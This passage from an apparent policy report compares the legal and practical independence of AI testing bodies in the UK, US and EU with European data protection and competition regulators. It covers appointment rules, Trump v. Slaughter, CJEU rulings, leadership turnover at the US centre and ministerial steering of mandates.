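Across the 87 agencies in the larger study, the simple correlation between formal and de facto independence was only 0.03. Hanretty and Koop found a link only after adjusting for differences between countries. A likely reason is that some countries with a strong rule of law give regulators weak legal protections. The median regulator scores below 0.3 on Gilardi's index in Germany and above 0.6 in Italy. If German ministers leave regulators alone without being legally required to, a simple comparison across Europe will hide any effect of legal protections.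 The adjustment is therefore sensible, but the result depends on measuring factors like the rule of law correctly.

Hanretty and Koop reran their analysis with Gilardi's original scores and formal independence still mattered, so the choice of index does not explain the disagreement. On balance, a stronger law probably makes a regulator somewhat more independent in practice, but has less effect than the habits of the country it works in.

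### Four bodies on a shortened index

The table below applies eight of Gilardi's questions to three AI bodies and to Germany's federal data protection commissioner, which EU law requires to be fully independent. It leaves out the questions about boards, and each of the other four groups of questions counts for a quarter of the total. The scores are this report's own.

| Question | UK AI Security Institute | US centre (CAISSI) | EU AI Office | German commissioner |
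|---|---|---|---|---|
| Head: length of term | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 |
| Head: who appoints | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Head: dismissal | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Relations: law declares the body independent | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Relations: who can overturn decisions | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Finance: source of budget | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Organisation: who decides internal structure | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Powers | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.75 |
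| Total | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.73 |
| Total without appointment and powers | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.71 |

The German scores are based mostly on the country's Federal Data Protection Act. Parliament elects the commissioner for five years on the government's proposal, and the commissioner can be removed only for serious misconduct or for failing to meet the conditions of the office. In purely domestic cases, only a court can overturn the commissioner's decisions. The score for powers is 0.75 because the German states have their own independent data protection authorities.

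Ministers set up the British institute without a statute, and the US centre still had none in June 2026, so no founding law gives either head a fixed term or limits their dismissal. The parent departments can also reorganise both bodies. In June 2025, for example, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the US centre under a new name, according to NIST.

For the AI Office, the European Commission is treated as the government. The office gets 0.25 for appointment, on the generous assumption that the whole Commission chooses its head, and 0.25 for powers, because those it exercises formally belong to the Commission. The EU treaties make the Commission independent of national governments, which gives the office some independence from them that the table does not show.

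A stricter coder could give all three AI bodies 0, as Gilardi did wherever a ministry regulated directly. The British and American totals come entirely from the 0.33 given for having no rule on dismissal, a kind of scoring Hanretty and Koop criticise. Other entries are debatable too, but changing any one of them would still leave a wide gap between the German commissioner and the AI bodies.

The AI Office's lead over the other two AI bodies is less solid. It comes from the questions on appointment and powers, which Hanretty and Koop dropped, and it disappears in the last row.

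### Bodies that cannot give orders

Gilardi designed his questions for regulators, and some of them fit a testing institute badly. One is about who can overturn the agency's decisions, but an institute without legal powers makes few decisions to overturn. A minister who dislikes its findings would be more likely to delay a report, cut a passage or steer the next test towards a different model. The index has no questions about publication or the choice of what to test.

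The question on powers, by contrast, can understate independence. An institute that only gives advice scores 0 on it, even if the advice is completely free of political influence, and so loses a quarter of the possible total in the shortened index.

The index also measures only independence from politicians. On the budget question, a body funded by fees from the industry it regulates scores 1, the maximum, and a body funded by the government scores 0. This scoring makes some sense for an electricity regulator with a legal right to collect its fees. For a testing body, it would reward dependence on companies that could withdraw their money. Companies can also refuse to cooperate with the US centre, and a founding rule about its head would not change that.

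Maggetti's indicators for companies would suit these bodies better, and so would the constraint half of the network method, if researchers could persuade AI companies and officials to answer the survey. Chief executive turnover will be little use as a measure for some time. The United States has had only one change of president since it announced its centre in November 2023, so the centre's vulnerability score could only be 0 or 100 per cent.

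A score near zero also cannot fall much further. If the US centre's senior officials moved to the White House, as the administration reportedly planned, politicians would control its work much more closely, but its score in the table would stay at 0.03.

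## Appointing and dismissing the people in charge

Hanretty and Koop found that the rules for an agency's head and board are the best guide to its formal independence. The statistical evidence on whether such rules prevent political interference comes from older regulators in Western Europe. The evidence on AI bodies consists only of individual cases, most of them from the US centre, which lost two directors between April and July 2026.

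### The parts of an appointment rule

Until June 2026 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, had most of the protections that lawmakers use to keep agencies independent. The president appoints its five commissioners and the Senate confirms them, according to Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026). They serve seven-year terms that end in different years, and no more than three may belong to the same party. They also had removal protection, a rule that lets politicians dismiss the people in charge only for stated causes. For the FTC these were "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office".

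Each part of such a rule blocks one way of controlling a body, and each leaves politicians a way round it.

| Part of the rule | What it should prevent | How politicians can get round it |
|---|---|---|
| Someone other than a minister nominates | A minister gives the post to an ally | The minister chooses the people who nominate |
| A parliament or senate confirms | Nobody outside the government examines the choice | An acting head does the job without confirmation |
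| Long fixed term | Each new government installs its own head | Ministers press the head to resign early |
| Staggered terms | One government picks the whole board | The government dismisses members or leaves seats empty |
| No renewal | A head tries to please ministers to win a second term | Ministers hint at a different job afterwards |
| Several heads instead of one | Control of one person gives control of the body | The government appoints a majority, or lets the board shrink until it can't act |
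| Limited grounds for dismissal | Ministers dismiss a head over an unwelcome decision | A new law abolishes or reorganises the body |

Staggered terms delay a president's control of a commission more than they prevent it. With five seats and seven-year terms, a seat opens about every 17 months, so a president can expect to fill three of the five in four years. The president can also immediately name a sitting commissioner as the new chair, as Donald Trump did on his first day back in office in January 2025.

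Several of these evasions need no change in the law. For example, British ministers replaced the chair of the competition authority in 2025 before his term was over. Ministers can also appoint an acting head, who may be as able as a permanent one but knows that they can end the appointment at any time without giving a reason. Reorganising a body usually takes more effort, because if a law created it, the government has to pass another law to change it. No law created the British and American AI institutes, so they lack this protection.

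### Partisan appointees at independent regulators

Strict rules may also change whom politicians choose. In *The Politicization of Regulatory Agencies*, Ennser-Jedenastik (2016) studied top appointments from 1996 to 2013 at more than 100 regulators in 16 West European countries, covering the same seven fields as Gilardi, from energy to food safety. He identified 786 chief executives, deputies and board members from press releases, government documents and more than 1,100 annual reports. He then searched biographical databases, networking sites and news archives for their links to political parties.

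He counted appointees as government partisans if they had ties to a party that was in government when they got the job. The tie could be public or party office, a candidacy, work as a political aide, or party membership. He also counted a handful of people whom journalists had described as close to a party, but leaving them out did not change the results. The method misses people who keep their party membership private, so the true number of partisans is probably higher.

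Ennser-Jedenastik measured formal independence from 0 to 100, using the parts of Gilardi's index that cover the head and the board. When agencies are weighted by appointments, 14 per cent of appointees at the least independent fifth had ties to a governing party, compared with 35 per cent at the most independent fifth.

The pattern held in an analysis of 684 appointees at 92 agencies that allowed for each agency's age and staff numbers, the rule of law, veto players, the year and differences between countries. Each extra point of independence went with a rise of about 3 per cent in the odds that an appointee was a government partisan. Across the actual range of scores, from 0 to 87, the estimated probability for an otherwise typical appointee rose from 3 per cent to 26 per cent, or to 28 per cent in a version that allowed for differences between fields instead of countries. The odds were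 also almost three times as high for chief executives as for other senior posts.

More formal independence therefore went with more partisan appointees, which is the opposite of what its designers want. Ennser-Jedenastik explains this by reversing the "ally principle", the idea that politicians give more freedom to officials who share their views. He argues that once a law has given an agency its freedom, politicians look for allies to run it. A minister who can give an agency orders has little reason to care who heads it, but if the law forbids orders, the appointment may be the minister's best chance to influence the agency. The higher figure for chief executives fits this account, because they have the most control over an agency.

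The link may have other explanations. Regulators may offer jobs for party supporters in countries where the civil service is hard to enter, and the public may pay less attention to who gets them. Countries where parties hand out public jobs might also write stronger protections because nobody would trust their regulators otherwise. Ennser-Jedenastik considers this second explanation less likely because the link also appears among agencies in the same country. His index also gives a higher score to agencies whose heads parliament appoints, and parliamentary parties may share out the seats among their own people. Part of the effect could then come from who makes the appointment rather than how well the law protects the appointee.

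### Whether party allies obey

Appointees with party ties won't necessarily obey their party. Ministers may choose a former colleague because they know that person is competent, and protection from removal lets partisans defy the minister who appointed them. Ennser-Jedenastik does not assume that partisans are worse at the job, and he did not test whether they decide cases differently. His figures are good evidence that politicians care more about appointments at independent agencies, but they can't show whether the politicians get what they want. They also don't count loyal appointees who never joined a party.

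His results are compatible with Hanretty and Koop's finding that heads of formally independent agencies are less likely to leave soon after a change of government. In earlier work, Ennser-Jedenastik found that strong legal independence protects executives with ties to the opposition, while such ties tend to shorten careers at weakly independent agencies. A government can thus bind its successor by appointing an ally whom the successor can't remove. The first head of a well-protected AI regulator could keep applying one government's view of AI risk, strict or lax, for years after voters replaced that government.

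Strong protection from removal therefore makes it more important who is appointed. A law that adds this protection could also require appointees to have relevant expertise, or give the opposition a say in the appointment. Ennser-Jedenastik did not test whether either measure works.

### From Humphrey's Executor to Trump v. Slaughter

The US Constitution limits how far Congress can protect officials from dismissal. In *Myers v. United States* (1926), the Supreme Court held that the president could dismiss a postmaster without the Senate's consent, because the president controls the people who carry out the laws.

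Nine years later the Court made an exception. President Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed William Humphrey, a conservative FTC commissioner, two years into a seven-year term without citing any of the causes the statute allowed. Humphrey soon died, and his executor sued for his unpaid salary. In *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935), the justices ruled unanimously for the executor. They reasoned that the FTC exercised no executive power because it mostly helped Congress by investigating and helped the courts by judging cases and recommending remedies. Congress later created many more agencies with similar protection against dismissal.

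Humphrey was hardly the kind of neutral expert that protection from dismissal is meant for. In an opinion attached to the 2026 ruling, Justice Neil Gorsuch wrote that Humphrey's main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican Party. Humphrey also had close ties to timber companies that had received bad publicity from an FTC investigation.

The Court later narrowed the exception. In 2010 it rejected an arrangement in which the only officials who could dismiss protected officials were themselves protected from removal. In 2020 it rejected removal protection for the director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, who headed the agency alone.

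In March 2025 President Trump dismissed the FTC's two remaining Democrats, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya, and told them that their service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and lost by six votes to three on 29 June 2026. In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), Chief Justice John Roberts argued as follows:

1. The Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president.
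2. Officials who carry out the laws use that power on the president's behalf.
3. The president can answer to voters for these officials only if he can dismiss them at will.
4. The FTC writes binding rules, judges cases and sues companies, all of which are executive tasks.

The majority concluded that the FTC's removal protection was unconstitutional and overruled whatever remained of *Humphrey's Executor*. Roberts also doubted that such protection takes politics out of an agency. He argued that officials protected from removal by the president often become more deferential to Congress.

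Justice Sonia Sotomayor, writing for the three dissenters, objected that no clause of the Constitution deals specifically with removal and that the ruling unsettled a practice dating to 1887, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026). Gillian Metzger, a law professor at Columbia University, told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that the ruling could give Trump direct control over almost every federal employee.

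The Federal Reserve, the American central bank, is an exception. In *Trump v. Cook*, decided the same day by five votes to four, the Court ruled against Trump's dismissal of one of the bank's governors. The Congressional Research Service reads the decision as upholding the governors' removal protection because of the bank's distinct history. A new AI agency would have no comparable history. *Supreme Court allows Trump to fire FTC member but not Fed director* (Bomboy, 2026) describes the decision as a narrow ruling that the administration had not let the governor argue her case.

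### What Congress could still give an AI agency

A federal agency that can block the release of an AI model, as Dario Amodei proposes, would almost certainly exercise executive power, so the president could dismiss its head at will. A body that only tests models and reports on them has a better chance of keeping its head protected from dismissal. The majority in *Slaughter* left room for such protection at bodies whose powers are "of an investigative and informative nature" and that help Congress with its own work. But it did not say where executive power begins, and a centre inside the Commerce Department would struggle to show that it works for Congress. The design most likely to keep the protection is probably a testing body outside the executive departments that reports to Congress and can't give companies orders. American lawmakers may therefore have to choose between giving an AI body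 strong powers and protecting its head from dismissal.

The law is less clear for "inferior officers", who work under a more senior official such as a department head. The Court has twice allowed Congress to restrict the dismissal of some of them. *Slaughter* did not address these officials directly, but the Congressional Research Service thinks its reasoning puts the restrictions in doubt. If Congress passed a statute for CAISSI, its power to protect the director from dismissal could depend on whether such restrictions remain lawful.

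Congress can also require the Senate to confirm an agency's leaders, set procedures the agency must follow, and demand a minimum number of members or a supermajority before a commission acts. Suppose an AI commission has five members, three of them from the president's party, and needs four votes for any decision. The president's allies would need a vote from at least one of the other two members. The president could dismiss both, but the commission could not act until someone filled one of their seats.

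If companies need the commission's approval to release a model, a president who wants AI investment has a reason to keep the commission working, because a paralysed commission would hold up every release. If companies may release a model unless the commission objects, the president could easily stop enforcement by dismissing commissioners, because a paralysed commission could not object.

### Handing the job to private experts

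Congress might try to avoid presidential control by delegating the work to a private body modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded overseer of American brokers. Kevin Frazier of the University of Texas School of Law examines this idea in *Move Fast and Delegate Things: Can a FINRA for AI Survive Constitutional Scrutiny?* (2026). The abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026).

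Frazier takes the case for delegation seriously but considers it incomplete. In its favor, the government knows less about AI than the companies do, its procedures are slow, and its institutions are poorly suited to the research that better tests require. Other countries might also trust an independent evaluator more than one that the US government runs alone. But he argues that audited self-regulation has failed repeatedly in similar ways and faces constitutional barriers that its supporters may underestimate.

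One example of such a barrier is the Supreme Court's 2010 decision on double protection, which concerned the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, a non-profit corporation that Congress created to oversee auditors. Although the board was private in form, the Court applied the removal rules to it because it exercised government power. The Court would probably treat an AI body with similar powers the same way.

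Courts also generally expect a private body that helps enforce federal law to work under a government agency. After *Slaughter*, the president can probably dismiss the leaders of such an agency at will and could use that power to influence the private body. The standards authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would avoid this problem because it would have no legal powers and no public supervisor.

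### Leadership changes at the US centre

The US centre's first director, Elizabeth Kelly, announced in February 2025 that she was leaving, soon after Trump took office. The director of NIST, the centre's parent agency, had already left, so neither body had a permanent leader (Fortune, 2025).

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former OpenAI and Anthropic researcher, to lead CAISI, but he was gone within days. According to MeriTalk, the Washington Post reported that the White House had him removed after realising that he used to work for Anthropic. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* also says that the White House intervened, four days into his tenure. *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher* (Mitchell, 2026) gives the Commerce Department's milder account, in which Burns was still going through onboarding when the department picked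 someone else, and an official thanked him for his willingness to serve.

A government can have good reasons to keep a company's former employee from running the body that tests that company's models. A written rule could bar such people for a fixed period, whichever company they came from. But Burns had also worked for OpenAI, and the press accounts mention only Anthropic as the problem. If those accounts are right, the White House was reacting to one company it disliked, and its decision did little to make the centre more independent of the industry.

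His successor, Chris Fall, had run the Energy Department's Office of Science during Trump's first term and was advising the deputy commerce secretary when he got the job. He resigned on 20 July after about three months, as Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported. In *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*, Bennet (2026) reports that a Commerce official said everyone had understood from the start that his appointment was temporary. In a letter to the commerce secretary, the Democratic congressman Ro Khanna (2026) referred to reports that the White House had forced out both men and asked why.

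Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, then became the centre's acting director. Commerce officials expected to name a permanent director within weeks, but ABC News reported in November that the centre still had no permanent director. Raman leads both the centre and NIST, which supervises it, so the centre has no leader of its own who could object to NIST's decisions.

Two people familiar with the centre's work told Transformer in July that it was still testing advanced models and doing research after the changes. But a director who can lose the job within four days, for reasons the government never fully explains, has little security when a test produces an unwelcome result.

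### Shared leaders at the UK institute

The British institute's leaders have no more legal protection than the American centre's, but the institute's best-documented leadership change went far more smoothly. Until the end of September 2026, Jade Leung was both the institute's chief technology officer and the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI. She gave up both full-time roles for personal reasons, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She then became vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took up a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution.

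Her government work went well beyond safety. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, thanked her for building up the institute, securing an AI deal with Ukraine and establishing AI Growth Zones, areas the government has set aside for data centres. She therefore helped the government attract AI investment and was also in charge of technology at the body that tests AI companies' models.

Nobody has shown that this affected a test, and Leung could take the institute's findings straight to the prime minister. But when ministers share a senior official with a testing body, they can influence it without dismissing anyone. Many statutes deal with this by barring a regulator's head from holding other public posts, and Hanretty and Koop's model gave that provision the most weight. If Britain had extended such a ban to the institute's senior staff, Leung would have had to choose between her two jobs, and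 the prime minister might have lost an adviser who knew the tests firsthand.

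## Ministers' instructions and the choice of what to examine

A body's head who is protected from dismissal may still have to take orders from ministers. Even where the law bans such orders, ministers can influence which cases the body takes up. The best evidence comes from a series of rulings on orders to data protection and energy regulators by the European Union's highest court, and from a study of how European competition authorities choose cases. The evidence on AI bodies consists of official announcements and, for the US centre, press reports based on anonymous officials.

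### When the risk of interference is enough

A 1995 EU directive required data protection authorities to act "with complete independence". Germany's state governments could still review, cancel or replace the decisions of the authorities that supervised private companies. Germany argued that the authorities only had to be independent of those companies, and that government review was the administration checking its own work.

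The Court of Justice of the European Union rejected this in *European Commission v Federal Republic of Germany* (2010). It accepted that the state governments meant only to keep the authorities within the law. But a government might favour a company that mattered to the regional economy, be in business with it, or want its databases for tax or police work. The Court held that "the mere risk" of political influence was enough for a breach, because an authority that expects to be overruled may give way in advance, which it called "prior compliance", and because an authority's decisions must be above any suspicion of bias. The European Commission, which brought the case, did not have to prove that any government had interfered.

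Germany also argued that in a democracy, officials with power over citizens must answer to a minister, who answers to parliament. The Court replied that elected politicians keep other forms of control. Parliament may define the authority's powers and require it to report, and either parliament or the government may appoint its managers. Courts can still review its decisions.

In *European Commission v Republic of Austria* (2012), the Court of Justice of the European Union held that Austria's ban on instructions to its data protection commission was not enough to make the commission independent. The member who ran the commission's daily business was a federal official whose superior in the civil service assessed them for promotion. The commission's staff belonged to the Federal Chancellery, the head of government's department, which the commission was supposed to supervise. *CJEU*, a case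 summary from the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights, lists a third fault, the chancellor's unconditional right to information about all the commission's work.

Hungary removed its data protection supervisor by reorganising the office. András Jóri began a six-year term in September 2008 but had to leave at the end of 2011, when a new authority replaced his post. The president appointed someone else to lead it for nine years, on the prime minister's proposal. In *Commission v Hungary* (2014), Hungary argued before the Court of Justice of the European Union that it could not restore Jóri without violating his successor's independence, but it lost the case. A state must let such an authority serve its full term, according to the Court's press release, *Judgment in Case C-288/12 Commission v Hungary* (2014). In a commentary on the case, Peers (2014) explains that governments may still redesign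 these authorities but need transitional periods that protect the people in office.

The Court went furthest in its 2021 ruling on Germany's energy regulator (case C-718/18). German law let the federal government decide by decree how the regulator should calculate charges for using electricity and gas networks. EU directives gave that task to the regulator, and the Court held that the regulator had to carry it out independently of both the government and the legislature. Governments could still issue general policy guidelines, but only on matters outside the regulator's duties.

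These rulings set a legal standard and do not measure how often officials give way to pressure. Prior compliance is very hard to observe, because an authority that drops a case to avoid a quarrel leaves much the same record as one that drops it because it thinks the case is weak. The Court presumed the danger, which is reasonable for a legal rule but is little evidence of how any particular agency behaves.

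Germany's competition authority shows that a regulator can be independent of political pressure even when it sits under a ministry. Guidi's *Delegation and Varieties of Capitalism* points out that the authority is under the economics ministry and that its president has no fixed term, while members of its Italian counterpart serve seven years and cannot be removed. Yet *Priority Setting as the Blind Spot of Administrative Law Enforcement* (Brook and Cseres, 2024) describes the German authority as highly independent of political pressure, and attributes this to the authority's court-like status and procedures.

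### Article 70 and the AI Office

The EU's current data protection regulation requires authorities to act with complete independence, remain free from direct and indirect influence, and neither seek nor take instructions from anybody. Article 70 of the AI Act requires national authorities to act independently and impartially, but it omits the word "complete" and does not mention instructions.

That omission probably means that Article 70 does not ban instructions. The drafters of the AI Act used stronger wording for certain high-risk AI systems, including those used in policing, border control and the courts, where the Act requires authorities that meet data protection standards of independence. This suggests that they meant to ask for less elsewhere. Lawyers could still argue that Article 70 bans instructions, because in the 2010 German case the Court said that a public body's independence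 normally means freedom to act without instructions or pressure.

The difference matters for Spain and Italy, which placed AI supervision close to ministers. Both arrangements would be vulnerable if the Court applied the test it used against Austria.

The AI Office is not a national authority, so Article 70 does not cover it. The office belongs to the Commission's department for digital policy, whose director-general reports to a commissioner. That commissioner is also responsible for helping Europe's technology industry grow, and the office promotes AI research and adoption. Nothing in the AI Act stops the office's superiors from telling it which model to examine first.

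The Commission's competition department has worked under a similar arrangement for decades. Brook and Cseres note that the department has unusual autonomy within the Commission, but that the commissioners, who are political appointees of the member states, vote on its final decisions. The EU consistently rejected proposals to make the department a fully independent agency. The AI Office could develop similar autonomy, but its superiors could take it away.

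### Choosing cases without giving orders

A regulator that can't pursue every possible violation has to set priorities, choosing which risks, companies or cases to examine. These priorities can matter more than any single decision, and outsiders find them harder to check. A company can appeal a fine, but the public may never learn about a case the regulator didn't open.

Checks on the choice of what to examine can be uneven. In the Commission's early competition work, according to Brook and Cseres, 20 or more officials reviewed a decision to open an investigation, while a single staff member could decide against formal action. This lasted until at least the 1970s.

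The two scholars examined how the European Commission and the competition authorities of the 27 EU countries and the United Kingdom set priorities. They coded legislation, court decisions and policy documents, and also used questionnaires and interviews with officials. Their data end in December 2020 and so miss some later reforms.

Authorities had different degrees of legal freedom to choose their cases. Some could drop any case they considered unimportant, others could drop a case only if doing so served the public interest, and a few had to investigate every possible violation that came to their attention. Even an authority with full legal freedom may have little practical choice if complaints take up its time, or if it lacks money and specialist staff. In Finland, for example, the authority had wide discretion but could reject only complaints that were clearly unjustified.

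Many authorities did little to explain their choices. Only 48 per cent adopted an agenda naming the industries or practices they would concentrate on, and 17 per cent consulted the public about one. Another 24 per cent had no criteria, their own or imposed from outside, for deciding which cases to pursue. Only 21 per cent assessed the effects of their priorities afterwards, and most of those assessments were unpublished or very short.

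Brook and Cseres group the authorities into four models.

| Freedom to choose | Controls on the choice | Examples | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Published criteria, court rulings or duties to give reasons | Netherlands, United Kingdom | Procedures take time and money |
| High | Few | European Commission | Outsiders can't easily detect bias |
| Medium | Strong outside controls, such as a public interest test | Croatia, Czech Republic | Complaints leave little room for planning |
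| Low | Duty to investigate everything | France and Spain, before a 2019 EU directive took effect | Minor cases use up resources |

The study concludes that no model is best, because more openness usually makes authorities slower and somewhat less independent. It did not test whether authorities under one model caught more cartels or resisted more political pressure, so it is better evidence of how much the rules vary than of their effects.

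The British and American AI institutes come closest to the second model. No law requires them to test every AI model or explain why they left one out. In practice they have much less freedom, because they need companies' consent to see unreleased models and their parent departments can change their priorities.

### The British competition authority

British ministers have several ways to influence a regulator's priorities without intervening in individual cases. The Deregulation Act 2015 created a growth duty, which requires many regulators to consider whether their work promotes economic growth. In 2024 the government extended it to the energy, water and communications regulators. The business secretary also gives the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) a "strategic steer", a public statement of the government's priorities that the authority should consider but does not have to follow.

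In January 2025, a month after asking regulators for ideas to raise growth, ministers went further and replaced the CMA's chair. On 21 January the government announced that Marcus Bokkerink was stepping down and that Doug Gurr, a former head of Amazon's British business, would take over temporarily. Rachel Reeves, the chancellor, said Bokkerink had recognised it was time to make way for someone who shared the government's mission. Jonathan Reynolds, the business secretary, wanted regulators to make pro-business decisions that would bring growth and prosperity.

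The government had a serious case. Voters had elected it on a promise of growth, companies complained that merger reviews were slow and unpredictable, and the CMA chair's job includes setting the authority's direction. In May 2025 ministers published a new steer asking the CMA to favour growth and investment and to avoid duplicating foreign authorities' work on international deals, but they did not ask it to approve a particular merger.

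The timing and the choice of successor still looked bad. The CMA had just received new powers over the largest technology companies, and it was investigating the cloud computing market, in which Amazon is a leading supplier. Bokkerink's departure also showed the heads of other regulators that they could lose their jobs for disagreeing over growth. Under the rule the Court applied to Hungary, ministers could not have ended his term early merely because they wanted a different strategy.

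A week after the CMA's leadership changed, its cloud inquiry still provisionally recommended that the authority investigate Amazon and Microsoft under its new powers. An independent panel ran that inquiry, which probably helped to protect it. The authority became more accommodating on mergers, but its chief executive had announced a review of its approach in November 2024, before the chair left. The episode is strong evidence that ministers can change a regulator's leadership to suit their priorities, but the evidence that doing so changed the outcome of any case is much weaker.

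### New names and mandates at the AI institutes

With no statutes to amend, ministers could change what the two AI institutes examined by announcement. All three changes were public.

| Date | Change of name | Dropped or given less weight | Added or given more weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | UK AI Safety Institute to AI Security Institute | Bias and freedom of speech | Crime, including fraud and child sexual abuse; a joint team with the interior ministry |
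| June 2025 | US AI Safety Institute to CAISI | "Safety" in the name; standards for authenticating AI-made content | Foreign adversaries' AI; resistance to foreign regulation of American technology |
| Autumn 2026 | CAISI to CAISSI | The term "AI" | No major new duty in NIST's description |

The British government said that the new name reflected a focus on serious risks with security implications, such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime. It also said that the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The 2023 founding paper had listed bias among the effects on society that the institute would test for, so this reduced the institute's scope. But the institute kept its work on whether models might escape human control, and expanded it later in 2025.

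Some outsiders thought the change was an improvement. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025) argued that the word "safety" brought to mind speculative fears about AI destroying humanity, and that the British name drew attention to the institute's real work. People who take those fears seriously would disagree, as would people worried about biased hiring software. The dispute is about which harms matter most, and testing experts have no special authority to settle it.

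The American changes of June 2025 were more fundamental. According to Brookings, when the Commerce Department announced its institute in November 2023, it said the institute would help develop standards for safety, security and testing, and for authenticating AI-generated content. The institute would also give researchers places to study emerging risks and "address known impacts". In the 2025 announcement, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick complained that people had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. The renamed centre kept its voluntary agreements and security tests, and gained duties concerning foreign AI and foreign rules.

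The new priorities soon affected what the centre tested. In July 2025 the administration, in its AI Action Plan, told the centre to evaluate Chinese models, including for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions. In September the centre published an evaluation of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which it found less capable and less secure than American ones. The White House's choice of subject doesn't make the results wrong, but it is a reason not to treat the centre's published tests as a neutral sample of the world's riskiest models.

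The 2026 change mostly affected the centre's name. On 29 September President Trump signed an executive order to replace the term "Artificial Intelligence", according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), and by 12 October the centre had been renamed. Its main duties, as NIST describes them, have not changed since June 2025. A bigger change was under way in who managed the centre.

### White House managers at the US centre

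The White House seems to have become involved in running the centre in about April 2026. Lutnick invited the White House's science and cyber policy chiefs, Michael Kratsios and Sean Cairncross, to co-manage it then, according to a senior Commerce official whose account Reuters relayed from The Information. The White House reportedly had Collin Burns removed as director that month. It is not clear from these accounts how Kratsios and Cairncross divided the work with Lutnick, or whether anyone put the arrangement in writing.

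By autumn the White House was taking a larger part in AI policy. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the administration presented a voluntary accord with AI companies on the day Trump signed the order on terminology, and that the vice president praised working with the companies instead of regulating them. ABC News reported that Trump had asked the companies for "tremendous self-policing", but that the administration had not said how it would monitor them.

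A few days later, Trump named four officials to lead a new Super Intelligence Force. One was Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, whom he also made the administration's AI coordinator. The force has no statutory authority, according to *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026).

On 12 October, The Information first reported the plan to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, attributing it to a White House official. The informal reporting line that former officials described to the Associated Press in November could be part of the same plan or a looser version of it. The White House did not answer the AP's specific questions about the centre, but pointed to the new force and to a report on AI risks that Trump had requested from his council of science advisers.

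The White House official said that coordination problems with the Commerce Department had shown the need to bring the centre's leaders closer to decisions on AI. This is plausible. The centre has a role in the administration's framework for testing advanced models before release, and its work on cyberattacks and biological weapons concerns several departments. If it found a dangerous ability in a model days before its launch, a warning that had to pass through NIST and Commerce might arrive too late. Closer ties might also bring the small centre more prominence and money.

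Critics fear political interference and softened findings. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, told the Associated Press that she hoped nonpartisan or bipartisan experts would make such policy. Critics can cite the centre's loss of two directors and its halt in publishing reports, but neither they nor the press accounts have identified any finding that the White House altered.

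The move would remove the NIST managers who stand between the testers and the president's advisers, and who could refuse an improper request, ask for it in writing or warn Congress. It would not end any legal independence, because Trump already had authority over the centre through the commerce secretary. Officials who report directly to Kratsios would depend on him for their standing and perhaps their next job, much like the Austrian official whose superior assessed him for promotion. Kratsios would also oversee tests whose results could reflect badly on his own policy, since his office helped write the AI Action Plan, which aims to speed up American AI development.

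Coordination could improve without this arrangement if the centre sent urgent findings to the White House and NIST at the same time, while its staff continued to report to NIST. That would solve slow warnings, but not disagreements between Commerce and the White House about what the centre should do.

### Where a steer becomes interference

Elected governments have a good claim to decide which risks public money should address. Someone has to choose between testing for fraud and testing for bioweapons, and voters can remove a minister who chooses badly. Governments have no similar claim to decide what a test finds, because an election can't settle whether a model gives usable instructions for making a toxin.

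EU competition law tries to let governments guide general policy without directing individual cases. A 2019 directive requires national authorities to set their own priorities without taking instructions, but lets governments issue general policy rules or priority guidelines that do not concern a specific case. The OECD's *Case prioritisation and prosecutorial discretion by competition authorities* similarly distinguishes an authority's high-level priorities from its decisions on individual cases. Under a similar rule for AI, a minister could ask for more work on cyberattacks, but could not ask testers to put off examining one company's model until after its launch.

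The distinction between general and specific instructions works less well in AI because so few companies build the most advanced models. An instruction to concentrate on models with freely downloadable weights sounds general, but in a given month it might apply to one new release. A minister could also change a general priority after hearing about an awkward early result. The timing of an instruction and whom it affects therefore matter as well as its wording.

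Instructions to drop work are usually more dangerous than requests to add it, because a cancelled test leaves no result for others to question. But a small institute may have to cancel one test to make room for another, so a long list of requests can have the same effect as a ban. Ministers could limit this by letting the institute spend a fixed share of its budget on subjects it chooses.

A government that dislikes a finding can still act against it openly. Under German competition law, the economics minister may allow a merger that the competition authority has prohibited if the wider benefits justify it. In 2016 the minister did so for two supermarket chains, Edeka and Kaiser's Tengelmann, and drew heavy criticism. The authority's finding that the merger would harm competition remained on the record. A minister who wanted an AI model released despite a bad test could likewise publish the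 result and defend the release.

By these standards, the British change of February 2025 was a legitimate instruction. Ministers announced it publicly, applied it to all companies and did not tie it to a particular result. The American change of June 2025 mostly meets them too, except for the duty to resist foreign regulation. That duty gives the centre a reason to prefer results that make American models look safe, because a bad result could strengthen the case for foreign rules.

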